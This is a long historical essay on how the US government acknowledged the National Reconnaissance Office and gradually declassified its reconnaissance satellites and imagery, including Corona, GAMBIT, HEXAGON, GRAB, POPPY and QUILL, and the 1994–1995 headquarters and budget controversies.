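Faga sent his recommendations to Cheney and Gates on July 30. Gates was quite willing, but Cheney took longer to persuade. He worried that the government couldn't take back the admission if it turned out to be a mistake. In the early 1970s Helms had been similarly cautious when McLucas, then the NRO's director, suggested declassifying the agency. Helms feared that one harmless disclosure would eventually lead to damaging ones.

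Faga presented his case to Cheney and Gates in person on September 2. The government redacted the other officials' views from the released version of his notes, so it isn't clear who still objected. Cheney and Gates accepted most of his recommendations, but not those mainly about satellites that intercept signals. Gates wrote to Cheney the next day to recommend declassification.

The final version of that recommendation, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Declassification of Specified Information Relating to the National Reconnaissance Office* (1992), is dated September 15. In it, Gates used his own authority to determine that certain facts about the NRO no longer needed the protection of a compartment. He then recommended declassifying them because he judged that disclosing them would not damage national security. Lifting the compartment would have been enough for the armed forces,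 but declassification also made the facts public. The acting secretary of defense signed the declaration on September 17.

### The one-page announcement

Donald Atwood, the deputy secretary of defense, announced the decision the next day. The announcement, in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), follows Gates's wording almost exactly and adds that no other information about the NRO was declassified.

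| Subject | Disclosed | Still classified |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | An agency of the Defense Department that worked through that department and the CIA | Its internal structure |
| Mission | Reconnaissance from space and from assigned aircraft, for uses such as arms control, warning and military operations | The individual satellite systems, and the interception of signals from space |
| Money | Funding through the National Reconnaissance Program | The size of the budget |
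| People | The director, the deputy director and the deputy director for military support | The number of staff and all other names |
| Location | A Pentagon address and a telephone number | All other sites |

Atwood called the satellites "data collection systems", a phrase that could cover both cameras and radio receivers without confirming that any carried receivers. He confirmed the CIA's part in the NRO but did not say when the agency was founded. Officials had considered naming the heads of the NRO's directorates but left them out.

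The announcement drew very little reaction abroad. The State Department sent the text to its embassies and told diplomats not to go beyond it when answering questions. Faga remembered the attachés of a couple of countries mentioning the announcement to him, but knew of no real diplomatic effect.

### Staff who could not say where they worked

Daily life changed little at first for the NRO's employees. Shortly before the announcement, Faga sent separate memos to government staff, contractors and the heads of the intelligence agencies, explaining what would become public and warning against further disclosures. A person's connection with the NRO remained compartmented information, so an Air Force officer could now say that the NRO existed but could not admit to working there. In guidance issued on September 15, the agency also told staff which entrances to use so that reporters would not see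 them.

Officials also had to prepare for requests for records. In the 1970s the Pentagon had answered such requests by declining to discuss reconnaissance at all. An acknowledged agency would normally have to search its files and give a legal reason for each record or passage it withheld. David Addington, the Defense Department's general counsel, therefore drafted a letter asking the Speaker of the House for a National Reconnaissance Office Security Act. The act would have exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act and other legal requirements to provide information about its organization, functions and files on intelligence collection. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

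The NRO later obtained much of this protection in other ways. It received an exemption for its "operational files", the records that document how it collects intelligence. An agency must ordinarily find the records a person requests before deciding what to black out. The exemption means the NRO does not have to search its operational files, so the requester does not receive even a censored copy.

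Another law, section 424 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the NRO withhold its organization, its functions, and the number, names, titles and salaries of its employees, unless the President requires disclosure or the information is for Congress. In June 2017, nearly twenty-five years after the announcement, the NRO cited this law in a letter to someone who had asked for its redaction guide. The agency's links with contractors also stayed secret for some time. The Jeremiah Panel, a later review of the agency's future led by a retired admiral, was still considering whether they should remain classified.

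### Later admissions about current operations

The government later released a great deal about retired satellites, but it acknowledged current operations slowly and piecemeal. It first acknowledged the signals satellites, which Cheney and Gates had left out in 1992, though accounts differ on whether this happened in 1995 or 1996. According to Richelson, a little over a year before December 1996 the DCI declassified the fact that the United States collected signals intelligence from space, which places the decision in late 1995. The later date may refer to a public statement of the policy.

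The NRO began acknowledging its rocket launches in December 1996, since outsiders could already recognize them from the launch site and from orbits that amateurs often worked out. In a message to senior managers on December 13, the agency called the change "a calculated risk management decision" and mentioned outside pressure for openness. Five days later the deputy director told staff that the change would make the security system more credible, much as Faga had argued about the agency's name. In March 1997 the NRO declassified further details, including its operations at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, without a public announcement.

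The government was just as quiet on June 9, 2008, when it declassified the fact that it operated radar satellites, which make images with radar instead of a camera. They had been an open secret since before one was launched in December 1988.

On October 15, 2008, the NRO acknowledged its presence at five ground stations that receive data from its satellites. Three were in the United States, at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado, and Las Cruces in New Mexico. The others were Pine Gap in Australia and Menwith Hill in Britain. Journalists and scholars had written about most of them for years. The Australian researcher Desmond Ball had published a book in 1980 on American installations in Australia.

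Tucker and colleagues had doubted in 1972 that anyone could enforce a line between the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance and "facts about" it. In 2008 the NRO tried to enforce such a line by requiring every employee and every contractor with an NRO badge to take a course on what the announcement allowed them to discuss. They could not get approval to visit the stations until they had completed it. The agency kept the stations' histories and the locations of its other classified sites secret.

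## How did Corona's photographs become public?

The government declassified Corona in February 1995, but it had come close to doing so more than twenty years earlier. After the last mission, in May 1972, the CIA made a history film called *A Point in Time*. According to Richelson, officials seriously considered declassifying Corona that year to show that the United States could monitor its new arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and they prepared the film for possible release. But in June Kissinger decided not to acknowledge the satellites, so the CIA could not show the film to the public.

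Also in 1972, technicians assembled a Corona camera from available parts for a classified display at the National Photographic Interpretation Center. At the dedication, Helms, then the DCI, said he hoped the camera could go to the Smithsonian once the world accepted satellite reconnaissance. The NRO officer McDonald writes in *Opening the Cold War Sky to the Public* that the Smithsonian asked for it in 1973, 1976, the early 1980s and 1990. Successive DCIs refused each time, citing national space policy and the need to protect intelligence sources and methods. Carter had acknowledged photographic satellites in 1978, so the last two refusals protected only the details of a camera long out of use.

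### Scientists, soldiers and historians

In the spring of 1992, after discussions with Senator Al Gore, Gates set up an Environmental Task Force to find out whether classified satellites could help scientists. The civilian Landsat satellites had photographed the Earth only since 1972, the year Corona ended, so Corona's film could extend the record of forests, lakes and cities back by more than a decade.

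The armed forces were more interested in recent pictures. After commanders complained about access to satellite imagery in the Gulf War, the new Central Imagery Office led a Classification Review Task Force, whose main aim was to remove compartments so that more military users could see the pictures. The task force also considered the archive, and by early 1994 it had recommended releasing everything from Corona and its sister programs, ARGON and LANYARD. It reasoned that the technology was crude compared with what was coming onto the commercial market. But by McDonald's figures, Corona's best pictures had a resolution of about two meters, still slightly sharper than anything on sale in 1995. The Russians were selling pictures with a resolution of about 2.5 meters, and most commercial satellites managed ten meters at best.

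A third group, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, wanted to write history. *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (Ruffner, 1996), an inside account by one of the Center's historians, describes how the Center planned a conference on satellites for February 1994. The Center meant to show the 1972 film and publish a book of documents, and it expected few problems.

Other officials soon raised objections. The United States would have to admit that it had photographed friendly countries as well as hostile ones for decades. The satellites had also photographed the United States itself, which might look like domestic spying. McDonald (1995), in *CORONA*, later explained that there was very little of this photography and that engineers had used it for purposes such as checking scale. He included a 1970 picture of the Merchant Marine Academy on Long Island as an example. The longest-lasting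 worry was that releasing the pictures and technology of the first cameras might leave the government unable to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests about later ones.

In June 1994 the intelligence agencies' lawyers advised that only the President, not the DCI, could declassify a satellite system. Planning for the conference stopped. That autumn the NRO began preparing its own event, with the National Space Club, for the 35th anniversary of the first successful Discoverer flight, and ran into the same obstacle.

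Gore, now vice president, revived the effort. The White House was still considering a general order on records more than 25 years old, which included Corona, and Gore pushed for a separate order on Corona alone. President Clinton signed it on February 22, 1995, and Gore announced it at CIA headquarters on February 24. The general order followed on April 17, according to Jeffery Charlston's survey of satellite declassification, published in 2010 and posted by the NRO. The separation saved less than two months, but it also gave satellite pictures their own rules.

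The agencies already had a deadline because of the historians, and the scientists gave the White House a reason for the release that it could announce. The official press release, NRO's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995), mentions the photographs' value to environmental science directly under its title. It also wrongly dates the signing to February 24.

### Executive Order 12951

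President Clinton's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) gave the intelligence agencies 18 months to transfer all Corona, ARGON and LANYARD imagery to the National Archives, with a copy for the US Geological Survey (USGS). Each picture was declassified when it was transferred. The order made no exceptions for particular countries or targets. Its definition of imagery included data on the satellite's position when it took each picture, which helps users work out what part of the Earth the picture shows.

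Imagery from every other reconnaissance satellite remained secret until the DCI decided otherwise. The DCI had to consult the secretaries of state and defense, set up periodic reviews, and report to the President each year. The aim was to release as much as national defense and foreign policy allowed. Clinton set a five-year deadline for reviewing imagery from obsolete satellites that had photographed broad areas on film, which in practice meant HEXAGON. The DCI could choose the timetable for any other obsolete satellite.

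Clinton also made this the only executive order governing the release of satellite imagery under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone requesting pictures from a later satellite therefore had to rely on the order's terms, not on the general rules for old secrets. This largely addressed the fear that releasing Corona's pictures would lead to the release of all later satellite imagery.

The order covered the photographs but not the documents about them. The technical records and analysts' reports based on Corona film stayed classified, and Ruffner had about 350 pages of these papers to publish by May. No rules existed for releasing them. In March, a team of declassification specialists, none of whom had released anything about satellites before, spent two weeks reviewing the pages line by line. They found codewords, cover arrangements, financial details and still-secret material from other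 kinds of intelligence.

On April 14 the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, asked for authority to release the technical details of the three programs. William Studeman, the acting DCI, agreed five days later. The worry about future records requests came up again almost at the last moment, and Studeman did not approve Ruffner's book until May 7. On May 23 the CIA handed out 600 copies of the book at the conference and showed *A Point in Time* in public for the first time. The Smithsonian received its camera that year, 22 years after first asking for one. In 1997 the NRO released about 38,000 more pages on the three programs, but no more pictures.

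### 800,000 photographs or 860,000?

Published image totals differ mainly because some cover only Corona and others include its sister programs, ARGON and LANYARD. CIA's *CORONA Declassified* lists over 800,000 images for Corona, while USGS's *Declassified Satellite Imagery* lists more than 860,000 for all three programs.

The USGS catalogue supports this explanation. *Global 0.05° Grid-Based Dataset of Keyhole Imagery with Spatio-Temporal Indicators (1960–1984)* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of frames the catalogue holds from each camera. The six Corona cameras account for 798,279 frames, ARGON for 38,035 and LANYARD for 891, a total of 837,205. That is still about 23,000 short of the USGS figure, perhaps because some frames were counted or catalogued differently. An older USGS page gives a total of about 880,000 for the same release. The official announcement in 1995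 added to the confusion by giving a true but imprecise figure of "more than 800,000" for all three programs.

### Lost mounds and mountain fields

Corona's photographs are useful to scientists mainly because they show the land in fine detail before modern farming and building changed it. Early Landsat pictures had pixels 60 to 78 meters across, too coarse to classify land use reliably, according to *The Applicability of a Complete Archive of Keyhole Imagery*, a study of China. Corona's later cameras could show individual fields and small ruins.

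In the Abu Ghraib district, west of Baghdad, archaeologists have used Corona film to look for tells, the mounds that build up where people rebuild a settlement on the same spot for centuries. *AI-ming backwards* (Pistola, Orrù and colleagues, 2025) compared Corona images with recent ones and checked the sites on the ground in 2023 and 2024. It found that farming, canals and towns had completely destroyed 38 percent of the sites, and that another 23 percent had lost more than half their area. A search of modern images alone would miss many of them.

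The team already had a neural network trained to find tells in modern satellite pictures of southern Iraq. They retrained it on 208 images of Abu Ghraib, of which 88 each contained a possible tell and 120 contained none. Each image covered a square two kilometers on a side and came with a map marking which pixels belonged to a mound. Because 208 images is very few for this kind of training, the researchers made more by cropping, rotating and blurring copies. They first adjusted only the last part of the network, then retrained all of it more slowly so that it would not lose what it had already learned.

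With Corona images, the model reached an accuracy of about 90 percent. The earlier model reached about 80 percent, but in a different region, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The area that both the retrained model and the archaeologists outlined was more than 85 percent of the total area that either outlined. The stronger evidence is that the retrained model identified four sites that the archaeologists had missed with traditional methods, and they confirmed all four by visiting them.

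*Rural-urban transformation shapes oasis agriculture in Morocco’s High Atlas Mountains* used the film on a much smaller scale, to trace farming around the village of Tizi N'Oucheg. The researchers divided the land into cultivated fields, uncultivated fields and buildings, using Corona pictures from 1967 and 1972, a HEXAGON picture from 1984, commercial images from 2003 and 2016, and their own drone photographs from 2022. They checked the recent map by visiting 125 plots with a GPS receiver. For land use they could not check in person, they showed printed maps to farmers over 50 and asked them to verify it. This check is sensible but weakest for the 1967 picture, because a farmer who was 51 in 2022 had not been born when it was taken.

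The archive's coverage is concentrated on places that intelligence officers wanted to see, such as Soviet industrial sites and Chinese nuclear facilities. Wang and colleagues measured this by laying a grid of about 25 million points over the Earth and recording how many pictures covered each one, on how many dates and at what resolution. Their counts are upper limits on usable coverage because they include cloudy pictures.

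Cost is another obstacle. The USGS charges $30 to scan a frame, after which anyone can download it free. Wang and colleagues counted only 62,715 frames that had been scanned this way, about 4 percent of the more than 1.4 million catalogued from Corona and later satellites. They cite an estimate that buying enough additional pictures to cover China three times in fine detail would cost $100,000 to $150,000.

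### GRAB and POPPY

Clinton's order applied only to pictures, not to satellites that intercepted signals. Those satellites could be considered for declassification only after the DCI acknowledged signals collection from space. The oldest of them was GRAB, which the Navy launched on June 22, 1960, two months before Corona's first successful mission. The Navy announced GRAB's experiment to measure solar radiation but kept its other payload secret. That payload picked up signals from Soviet air-defense radars and relayed them to huts around the world, where operators recorded them on tape. Charlston writes that fewer than 200 people knew the details and that only two of the five missions succeeded.

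POPPY, GRAB's successor, operated from 1962 to 1977 and also detected radar on Soviet ships. In August 1997 the head of the National Security Agency proposed declassifying it. The following month the commander of the Naval Research Laboratory, which had built both satellites, asked to release GRAB in time for the laboratory's 75th anniversary. Keith Hall, the NRO's director, realized that POPPY would not be approved by then, so he handled the two separately. The DCI's office approved GRAB by May 1998. Approval for POPPY, which had no such deadline, took until August 2005.

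Anniversaries also helped determine when photographic satellites were declassified. The NRO had wanted to mark 35 years of Corona, and it later declassified GAMBIT and HEXAGON for its own fiftieth anniversary.

### Sharp pictures and Israel

In March 1997 Hall proposed a release on the scale of Corona's, covering the pictures and technology of the GAMBIT and HEXAGON satellites, and he hoped to finish it that year. GAMBIT took close-up pictures, first with a camera called KH-7 and then with the better KH-8. HEXAGON's KH-9 system photographed wide areas in detail, and on some missions it also carried a coarser camera for making maps.

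One objection to releasing images from the KH-8 and the main KH-9 camera was that they would show other countries how much American satellites had been able to see. The images were sharper than even those from the commercial satellites that began to fly in 1998. The State Department supported releasing some of the imagery immediately, but in September 1998 it apparently suggested postponing a decision on the main KH-9 camera. Richelson infers from its partly redacted letter that the department also wanted to avoid a foreign reaction strong enough to make Washington restrict commercial satellite images.

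Some officials also opposed releasing any pictures of targets in Israel. In October 1998 the CIA supported releasing all KH-7 imagery, but two of its own area divisions did not. Their names are blacked out, though Richelson thinks one was probably responsible for Israel. By June 2000 the State Department's intelligence bureau was recommending the release of KH-7 pictures except those of Israel. Corona's film had become public without any such exception, so the objection was to KH-7's sharper view of Israel or to the politics of showing it, not to admitting that the satellites had flown over.

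Officials had given all the approvals by August 2000, but the pictures did not come out until September 2002. The government then released the KH-7 imagery, except that of Israel, and the pictures from HEXAGON's mapping camera. KH-7's resolution had improved from four feet to two, so its pictures were sharper than Corona's. The mapping camera's resolution was only 20 to 30 feet. All pictures from KH-8 and from HEXAGON's main camera stayed secret.

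The NRO revived the larger plan in 2010. By then the director of national intelligence (DNI) had replaced the DCI as head of US intelligence. In July the acting DNI declassified the names GAMBIT and HEXAGON and said everything else would remain secret until formally reviewed. Bruce Carlson, the NRO's director, protested that this intruded on his authority, and in September the new DNI, James Clapper, agreed to leave declassification decisions to the NRO.

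Carlson still did not control the film, which belonged to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so in September 2011 the NRO published long histories of both programs with most of the pictures blacked out. In December it posted versions with significant KH-8 and KH-9 imagery. According to USGS's *Declass 3*, the government declassified almost all the pictures from HEXAGON's high-resolution camera in 2012, under the policy that had begun with Corona.

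### One request for records about QUILL

QUILL was a radar satellite that flew only once, in December 1964. For decades outside experts could not match the launch to any known program. In June 1999 someone requested documents about it under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRO gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that the records existed. By late 2001 researchers had identified the satellite anyway.

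Another request arrived in 2009, and this one led to a declassification. That September, Betty Sapp, the NRO's principal deputy director, wrote to the director of national intelligence that she had been advised the agency could not legally keep QUILL's existence as a radar satellite classified. His deputy declassified only that fact on November 27. NRO staff then prepared histories and documents about the program, which the agency released in July 2012.

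Between the two requests, in June 2008, the government acknowledged that it operated radar satellites, which Richelson cites as a basis for declassifying QUILL. Before then, admitting to a radar satellite from 1964 would have revealed that the United States used the technique. Afterward there was much less left to protect. General Allen had warned in 1974 that disclosures were wedges that would open the way to more. He was right in this case, although it also took persistence from the public and a legal opinion.

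### How long did the satellites wait?

Richelson lists nine programs or cameras with the years in which they ended and became public. The table below adds Corona.

| Program or camera | Ended | Declassified | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | 1962 | 1998 | 36 |
| LANYARD | 1963 | 1995 | 32 |
| QUILL | 1964 | 2012 | 48 |
| ARGON | 1965 | 1995 | 30 |
| KH-7 | 1966 | 2002 | 36 |
| Corona | 1972 | 1995 | 23 |
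| POPPY | 1977 | 2005 | 28 |
| KH-9 mapping camera | 1980 | 2002 | 22 |
| GAMBIT | 1984 | 2011 | 27 |
| HEXAGON | 1986 | 2011 | 25 |

Richelson's intervals for the nine average 30.4 years, but he gives QUILL's as 38 years when it was 48. Correcting this raises the average to 31.6, and adding Corona's 23 years lowers it to 30.7. Two of his other dates are each off by a year, but these errors cancel out in the average. ARGON's last mission flew in 1964 and KH-7's in 1967.

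Much of the delay came after the NRO had decided that a program could be made public. When Hall made his proposal in 1997, GAMBIT had been out of service for 13 years and HEXAGON for 11. The full release took another 14 years. The delay therefore reflects the number of offices that had to agree as well as the sensitivity of the satellites.

The average probably understates how long such secrets last, because it leaves out every retired program that is still classified. *Stars in the sky* (Day, 2025) describes a family of small signals satellites that the Air Force began launching in 1963 from the sides of larger satellites. The program ran for more than 40 years, and the government did not release significant information about its later satellites, such as URSALA, RAQUEL and FARRAH, until early 2025.

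## What did the secrecy gain, and what did it cost?

American officials hid the satellites chiefly from the Soviet Union, which was hard to fool. Charyk did not think the Discoverer story had fooled Moscow. In July 1974 the NRO's staff prepared papers for Plummer's meeting with the President's intelligence advisory board. Those papers, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Discussion with the PFIAB* (1974), say it was generally agreed that Russia was comfortable with satellite reconnaissance.

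Soviet leaders could know that the satellites existed without knowing how good they were. In 1978 William Kampiles sold them the manual of the KH-11, which described some of the satellite's capabilities and could help Soviet officers decide what to hide and when. The NRO's name, which was still classified, could not help them do this. Keeping it classified did nothing to prevent the sale, because the leak came from inside the CIA. Moscow could presumably have read in the manual about the nearly instant pictures that Americans did not officially hear of until 1987.

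On the American side, secrecy got in the way of people who needed the satellites. According to Richelson, the Fuhrman panel found in 1992 that hiding the NRO's existence limited its dealings with customers. That November, two months after the government acknowledged the NRO, an internal study found that BYEMAN might still be keeping information from people with a legitimate need for it.

The secrecy made even cleared people nervous. R. James Woolsey, who became DCI in 1993, recalled that when he worked on NRO satellites as a Pentagon lieutenant in 1968, he once said the agency's initials in a corridor to a colleague on the same project and was afraid he had committed a security violation. His story is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), the record of an August 1994 hearing. At the hearing, Senator Howard Metzenbaum complained that committee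 members had been forbidden to say the agency's name in public while newspapers were printing it. By then the intelligence committees knew far more than Congress had in the 1960s, but they could not share it with voters.

### What the defenders claimed

The NRO's managers valued their freedom to decide quickly. A Pentagon directive of June 1962 exempted the director from what the staff in 1974 called "unsolicited outside assistance". In March 1966 the Pentagon's head of research ordered that NRO money be held back until several questions were answered, but he withdrew the order after a visit from the NRO's director. The Pentagon's systems analysts tried and failed three times between 1966 and 1969 to apply the department's normal management methods to the NRO.

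All these challengers worked inside the Defense Department and already knew about the NRO, so hiding its name could not have stopped them. The agency's director prevailed because he had a charter and could appeal to the most senior officials. In 1969, for example, Laird told an assistant secretary, Robert Froehlke, to oversee intelligence, including the National Reconnaissance Program. McLucas protested that he no longer knew whose guidance to follow, and in March 1970 Laird ruled that Froehlke did not need to review the program internally.

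Compartments contributed more to this independence than the secret name did. The staff wrote that rigorous security had improved the agency's streamlined management by controlling access to information. They wanted to restrict BYEMAN to people who directly influenced decisions and refer everyone else to TALENT-KEYHOLE. They said that TALENT-KEYHOLE already held all the pertinent data on the satellites and their capabilities, except costs, contract structure and technical contract specifications. If they were right, by 1974 BYEMAN was protecting the agency's business arrangements as much as its cameras.

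Contractors liked those arrangements. Metzenbaum credited part of the NRO's success to flexible contracts, which gave companies a good profit on expensive programs that produced only a few satellites. But he also described a "cozy relationship" with a small group of firms, and some "truly horrendous" cost overruns. He said the agency bought more satellites than it needed, partly to keep contractors in business, and new designs had to wait until the old stock was used up. The NRO had told Congress in the 1970s that its costs typically grew by only about 8 percent. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and secrecy made it difficult for outsiders to check either.

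The claim that silence prevented a Soviet attack is hard to test, though Carter's announcement in 1978, the nearest thing to an experiment, provoked no attack. The NRO's staff had better evidence that silence helped with other countries. They noted in 1974 that NASA was having some difficulty abroad over its publicized Earth-observation satellite and Skylab space station, while official silence had kept foreign governments from objecting to the spy satellites. But both arguments were about admitting to the satellites, and the government could have stayed silent about those without hiding an office in the Pentagon.

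In November 2000 a commission set up by Congress argued that openness had gone too far. The commission warned, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program*, that widespread knowledge of the agency and public speculation about how its satellites were used had helped terrorists and other adversaries learn to hide from them. Senator Bob Kerrey, one of its chairmen, said, "We've got to get back to black". The commission also blamed the NRO's decline on inadequate funding and on less attention from the President, the secretary of defense and the DCI. It wanted a secret Office of Space Reconnaissance inside the agency, under the same director, with its own compartment and exemptions from many procurement rules, but it did not propose to hide the NRO itself again. Even these advocates of secrecy thought that an acknowledged agency could protect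 new technology.

### A theory of secret innovation

Secrecy may also help an organization try ideas that its leaders would otherwise reject. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a researcher has a risky idea and needs a pilot study to find out whether it works. The study causes political damage, such as a charge of waste or a scandal over the researcher's methods. In an open organization the researcher's manager must approve the study and take the blame, but in a secret one the researcher can start alone and bear most of the harm, while the manager can plead ignorance.

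To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the study has an even chance of success, and success is worth 50 to each person. Whoever is responsible for the study loses 20 politically, and whoever approves the finished product loses another 20. A person who is not responsible loses only a quarter of either amount.

If asked openly, the manager expects to gain half of 30 (50 minus 20), or 15. The study costs 20, so the manager refuses. If the researcher works in secret, the manager's share of that cost falls to 5, leaving an expected gain of 10. The researcher pays the full 20 for the study but only 5 for the product. The researcher's expected gain is therefore half of 45, or 22.5, which is just enough to make the study worthwhile. In general, suppose the study costs k, the manager's expected gain is V, and a manager who doesn't know about the study bears a share x of its cost. The manager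 refuses open research when k is greater than V, but benefits from secret research as long as xk is less than V.

The manager will therefore choose not to look, even if looking took no effort and would reveal everything. A manager who looked would have to stop the study and would gain nothing. The manager also needs the researcher to report the results honestly, which requires someone who cares little about how controversial the research is but a great deal about the harm a bad product could do. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots". They extend the argument to Congress, which may tolerate some abuse because it wants the inventions, or because closer oversight would make leaks to foreign rivals more likely.

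Their first case is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to learn mind control. Allen Dulles authorized it in 1953 with $300,000 exempt from financial controls. Sidney Gottlieb's researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. One of those people, an Army employee named Frank Olson, died in a fall from a hotel window days later. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment but did not investigate the whole program. After about a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. The managers behaved much as the model predicts, but the secrecy led to serious abuse and produced no invention.

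The second case is Corona. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, forbade even mock-ups of the WS-117L satellite without specific prior approval, and refused to fund serious development. Colonel Frederic Oder, who worked on the project, then helped devise a plan called Second Story, in which the Air Force would publicly cancel the satellite and replace it with a scientific one while the CIA secretly restarted the original. Joseph and Poznansky treat this as a rare chance to see how an open organization handled the same idea, which it rejected.

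The comparison supports only part of the theory. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 changed American opinion about space so much that Joseph and Poznansky exclude the period after it from their test. Eisenhower approved Corona in that period, and he knew what he was approving, whereas the manager in the model avoids finding out. Fear of a diplomatic ban on satellite reconnaissance was also a motive for moving the program to the CIA.

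Neither MKULTRA nor Corona shows that an organization must hide its existence to innovate. Both were secret programs inside the CIA, an agency the government had acknowledged since 1947. The secrecy that matters in the model is internal, between researchers and their superiors. The NRO's compartments provided some of this secrecy, and they remained in place after the government announced the NRO's existence in 1992.

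### The headquarters in Virginia

Less than two years after that announcement, the agency faced a public scandal over its headquarters. On August 8, 1994, President Clinton declassified the complex, which was under construction at Westfields, a business park in Chantilly, Virginia. It had four office towers and about a million square feet of space. *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the $310 million complex as unknown to the agency's congressional overseers.

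That was wrong, as Senator John Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, admitted at the hearing two days later. Members had known that the NRO was building in northern Virginia, but not how large the project was or what it would cost. The Senate had even asked for the move, to bring together offices that were scattered between Washington and Los Angeles and competed with one another. *Westfields* (Moreno, 2015) reports that Faga later recalled the Senate side had been "pushing hard" for this.

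The committee received its information in pieces.

| Date | What the NRO gave the Senate committee |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Letters about bringing the offices together and buying the land |
| Early 1992 | A budget submission describing three towers with 800,000 square feet, without a cost |
| May 1992 | Written answers giving the costs of three towers and of adding a fourth, which together came to $402.9 million for 1993–1995 |
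| November 1992 | A staff briefing on four towers, with a construction cost of $175 per square foot |
| May or June 1994 | Charts giving a total budget of $347 million |

The committee's staff multiplied the figure from November 1992 by the floor area and got $186 million. They could have got a much higher total by adding up the answers from May, which also covered running costs, but the NRO did not give them that total. Dennis DeConcini, the chairman, said a search of the transcripts found no closed hearing in which Faga mentioned the complex. Faga replied that Congress had approved the headquarters in 1990 and that it was under budget, according to Washington Technology (1994).

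The NRO had budgeted $347 million for the building but by August expected to spend about $310 million. Its deputy director, Jimmie Hill, and its project manager, Roger Marsh, defended the building's size and price. The plan allowed 133 square feet per person, close to the government's guideline of 125, and the NRO said it could fit another 200 people. The committee's auditors found the building excessive in size and appearance. The Los Angeles Times (1995) later reported that it had 30 percent more office space than the agency needed.

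According to Hill, the NRO avoided the usual government construction agencies because it did not officially exist in 1990 and needed a building that nobody could identify as the government's. Rockwell, a contractor, held the land and the construction contracts in its own name. Hiding the agency therefore also kept the project away from the people who normally check government buildings.

The NRO had spread the cost of its headquarters through its "base" budget, the part for continuing operations, instead of listing the building as a new project. Woolsey suggested that the agency's long secrecy was partly to blame. DeConcini answered that the committee was cleared to see everything. The CIA had listed its own new building separately in the classified budget in the 1980s, so secrecy does not explain why the NRO's budget showed no total for the headquarters.

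Secrecy did give the habit more time to grow. Metzenbaum said that the NRO had never budgeted separately for the headquarters, even internally, and had trouble assembling the figures when auditors asked. Woolsey, who was responsible for the intelligence budget, had learned the cost only very recently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Get Smarter* called the affair a textbook example of unnecessary secrecy blocking oversight. That criticism is fairest for the period after September 1992, when the government had acknowledged the agency but kept its future headquarters secret for almost two more years.

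Congress had also failed to use the access it had. Warner said that only one committee staff member, Art Grant, had to follow the work of the 25 or 30 people preparing the NRO's budgets. Marsh replied that the agency had tried about eight times in two years to show Grant the site, and that Grant had been too busy each time. Grant drove past it on the way to and from work. DeConcini conceded that the committee should have asked more questions.

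The House intelligence committee sided with the agency, and in *No Intent Found to Deceive Congress on Virginia Facility* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1994) its chairman, Dan Glickman, rejected the charge of deception. A joint review by the Defense Department and the CIA reported in November. Richelson quotes its finding of "no intent to mislead Congress" and its criticism that the NRO had broken intelligence budgeting guidelines and presented its costs inconsistently. Moreno adds that the reviewers considered the price reasonable but the project poorly supervised. The evidence supports the finding of no intent, since an agency trying to conceal the cost would hardly have supplied the figures of May 1992.

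The Senate had already voted to limit spending on the headquarters to $310 million and to withhold $50 million until the review was finished, as DeConcini explained in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994). Congress then required a separate budget entry for any intelligence construction project above $750,000.

Senate auditors with clearances found the problem during a survey of intelligence buildings, not as a result of the NRO's acknowledgment. But the acknowledgment made it much harder to justify keeping their findings secret. Glickman thought the story spread because people could understand a building more easily than a satellite. Kerrey observed that the administration could have kept the project classified for years, leaving senators to argue about it in private.

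### The unspent billions

The next discovery was a surplus of unspent money. Congress paid for satellites years in advance, and when work on a contract ran late, the NRO carried the unspent money into the next year. Canceled programs and high cost estimates added to the surplus. In July 1995 a survey put the total at $1.7 billion. Further review raised it to $3.7 billion, more than ten times the budget for the headquarters.

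The National Reconnaissance Office said its own leaders were also surprised. Each program office had kept its own accounts and did not routinely report its balances to the comptroller at headquarters. The offices had been so secret that they were hidden from one another, "like safes located in safes". In December 1992 the agency replaced its Air Force, CIA and Navy programs with divisions for pictures, signals and communications, but did not combine their accounting systems at the same time.

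Compartments were therefore one cause of the problem, because they had allowed separate accounts to develop without anyone needing a total. The NRO's secret name was not a cause, since most of the period in question, from 1991 to 1995, came after the announcement, and the comptroller and the DCI had known about the NRO before then anyway. Either could have demanded regular figures from every office. Their failure to do so was bad management, which secrecy had made easy to overlook.

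The agency replied that carrying money forward was legal and necessary. A reserve kept satellites on schedule when budgets fell or technical problems caused delays, and officials argued that it saved money in the long run. John Deutch, who had succeeded Woolsey as DCI, told the Los Angeles Times that an inquiry had found nothing illegal. Kerrey agreed that no money had been lost or misspent. Some congressional staff believed that part of the money had paid for the headquarters.

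The Senate committee accepted that a satellite program needed some reserve, but considered the NRO's far too large. While the money sat in the agency's accounts, the government could not spend it elsewhere or use it to reduce the debt. Congress took back $1.2 billion and transferred another $820 million to pay for peacekeeping in Bosnia. It also ordered the inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department to investigate, and their *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996) examined how the agency was managed.

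The NRO's two top officials lost their jobs over the affair. Jeffrey Harris had become director only in May 1994, when the headquarters was well under construction and the balances had been growing for years. Hill had been a senior official throughout and had helped decide to build the headquarters covertly. Keith Hall and David Kier replaced them in 1996. Hall told staff that the financial practices behind the agency's early success could no longer satisfy its overseers.

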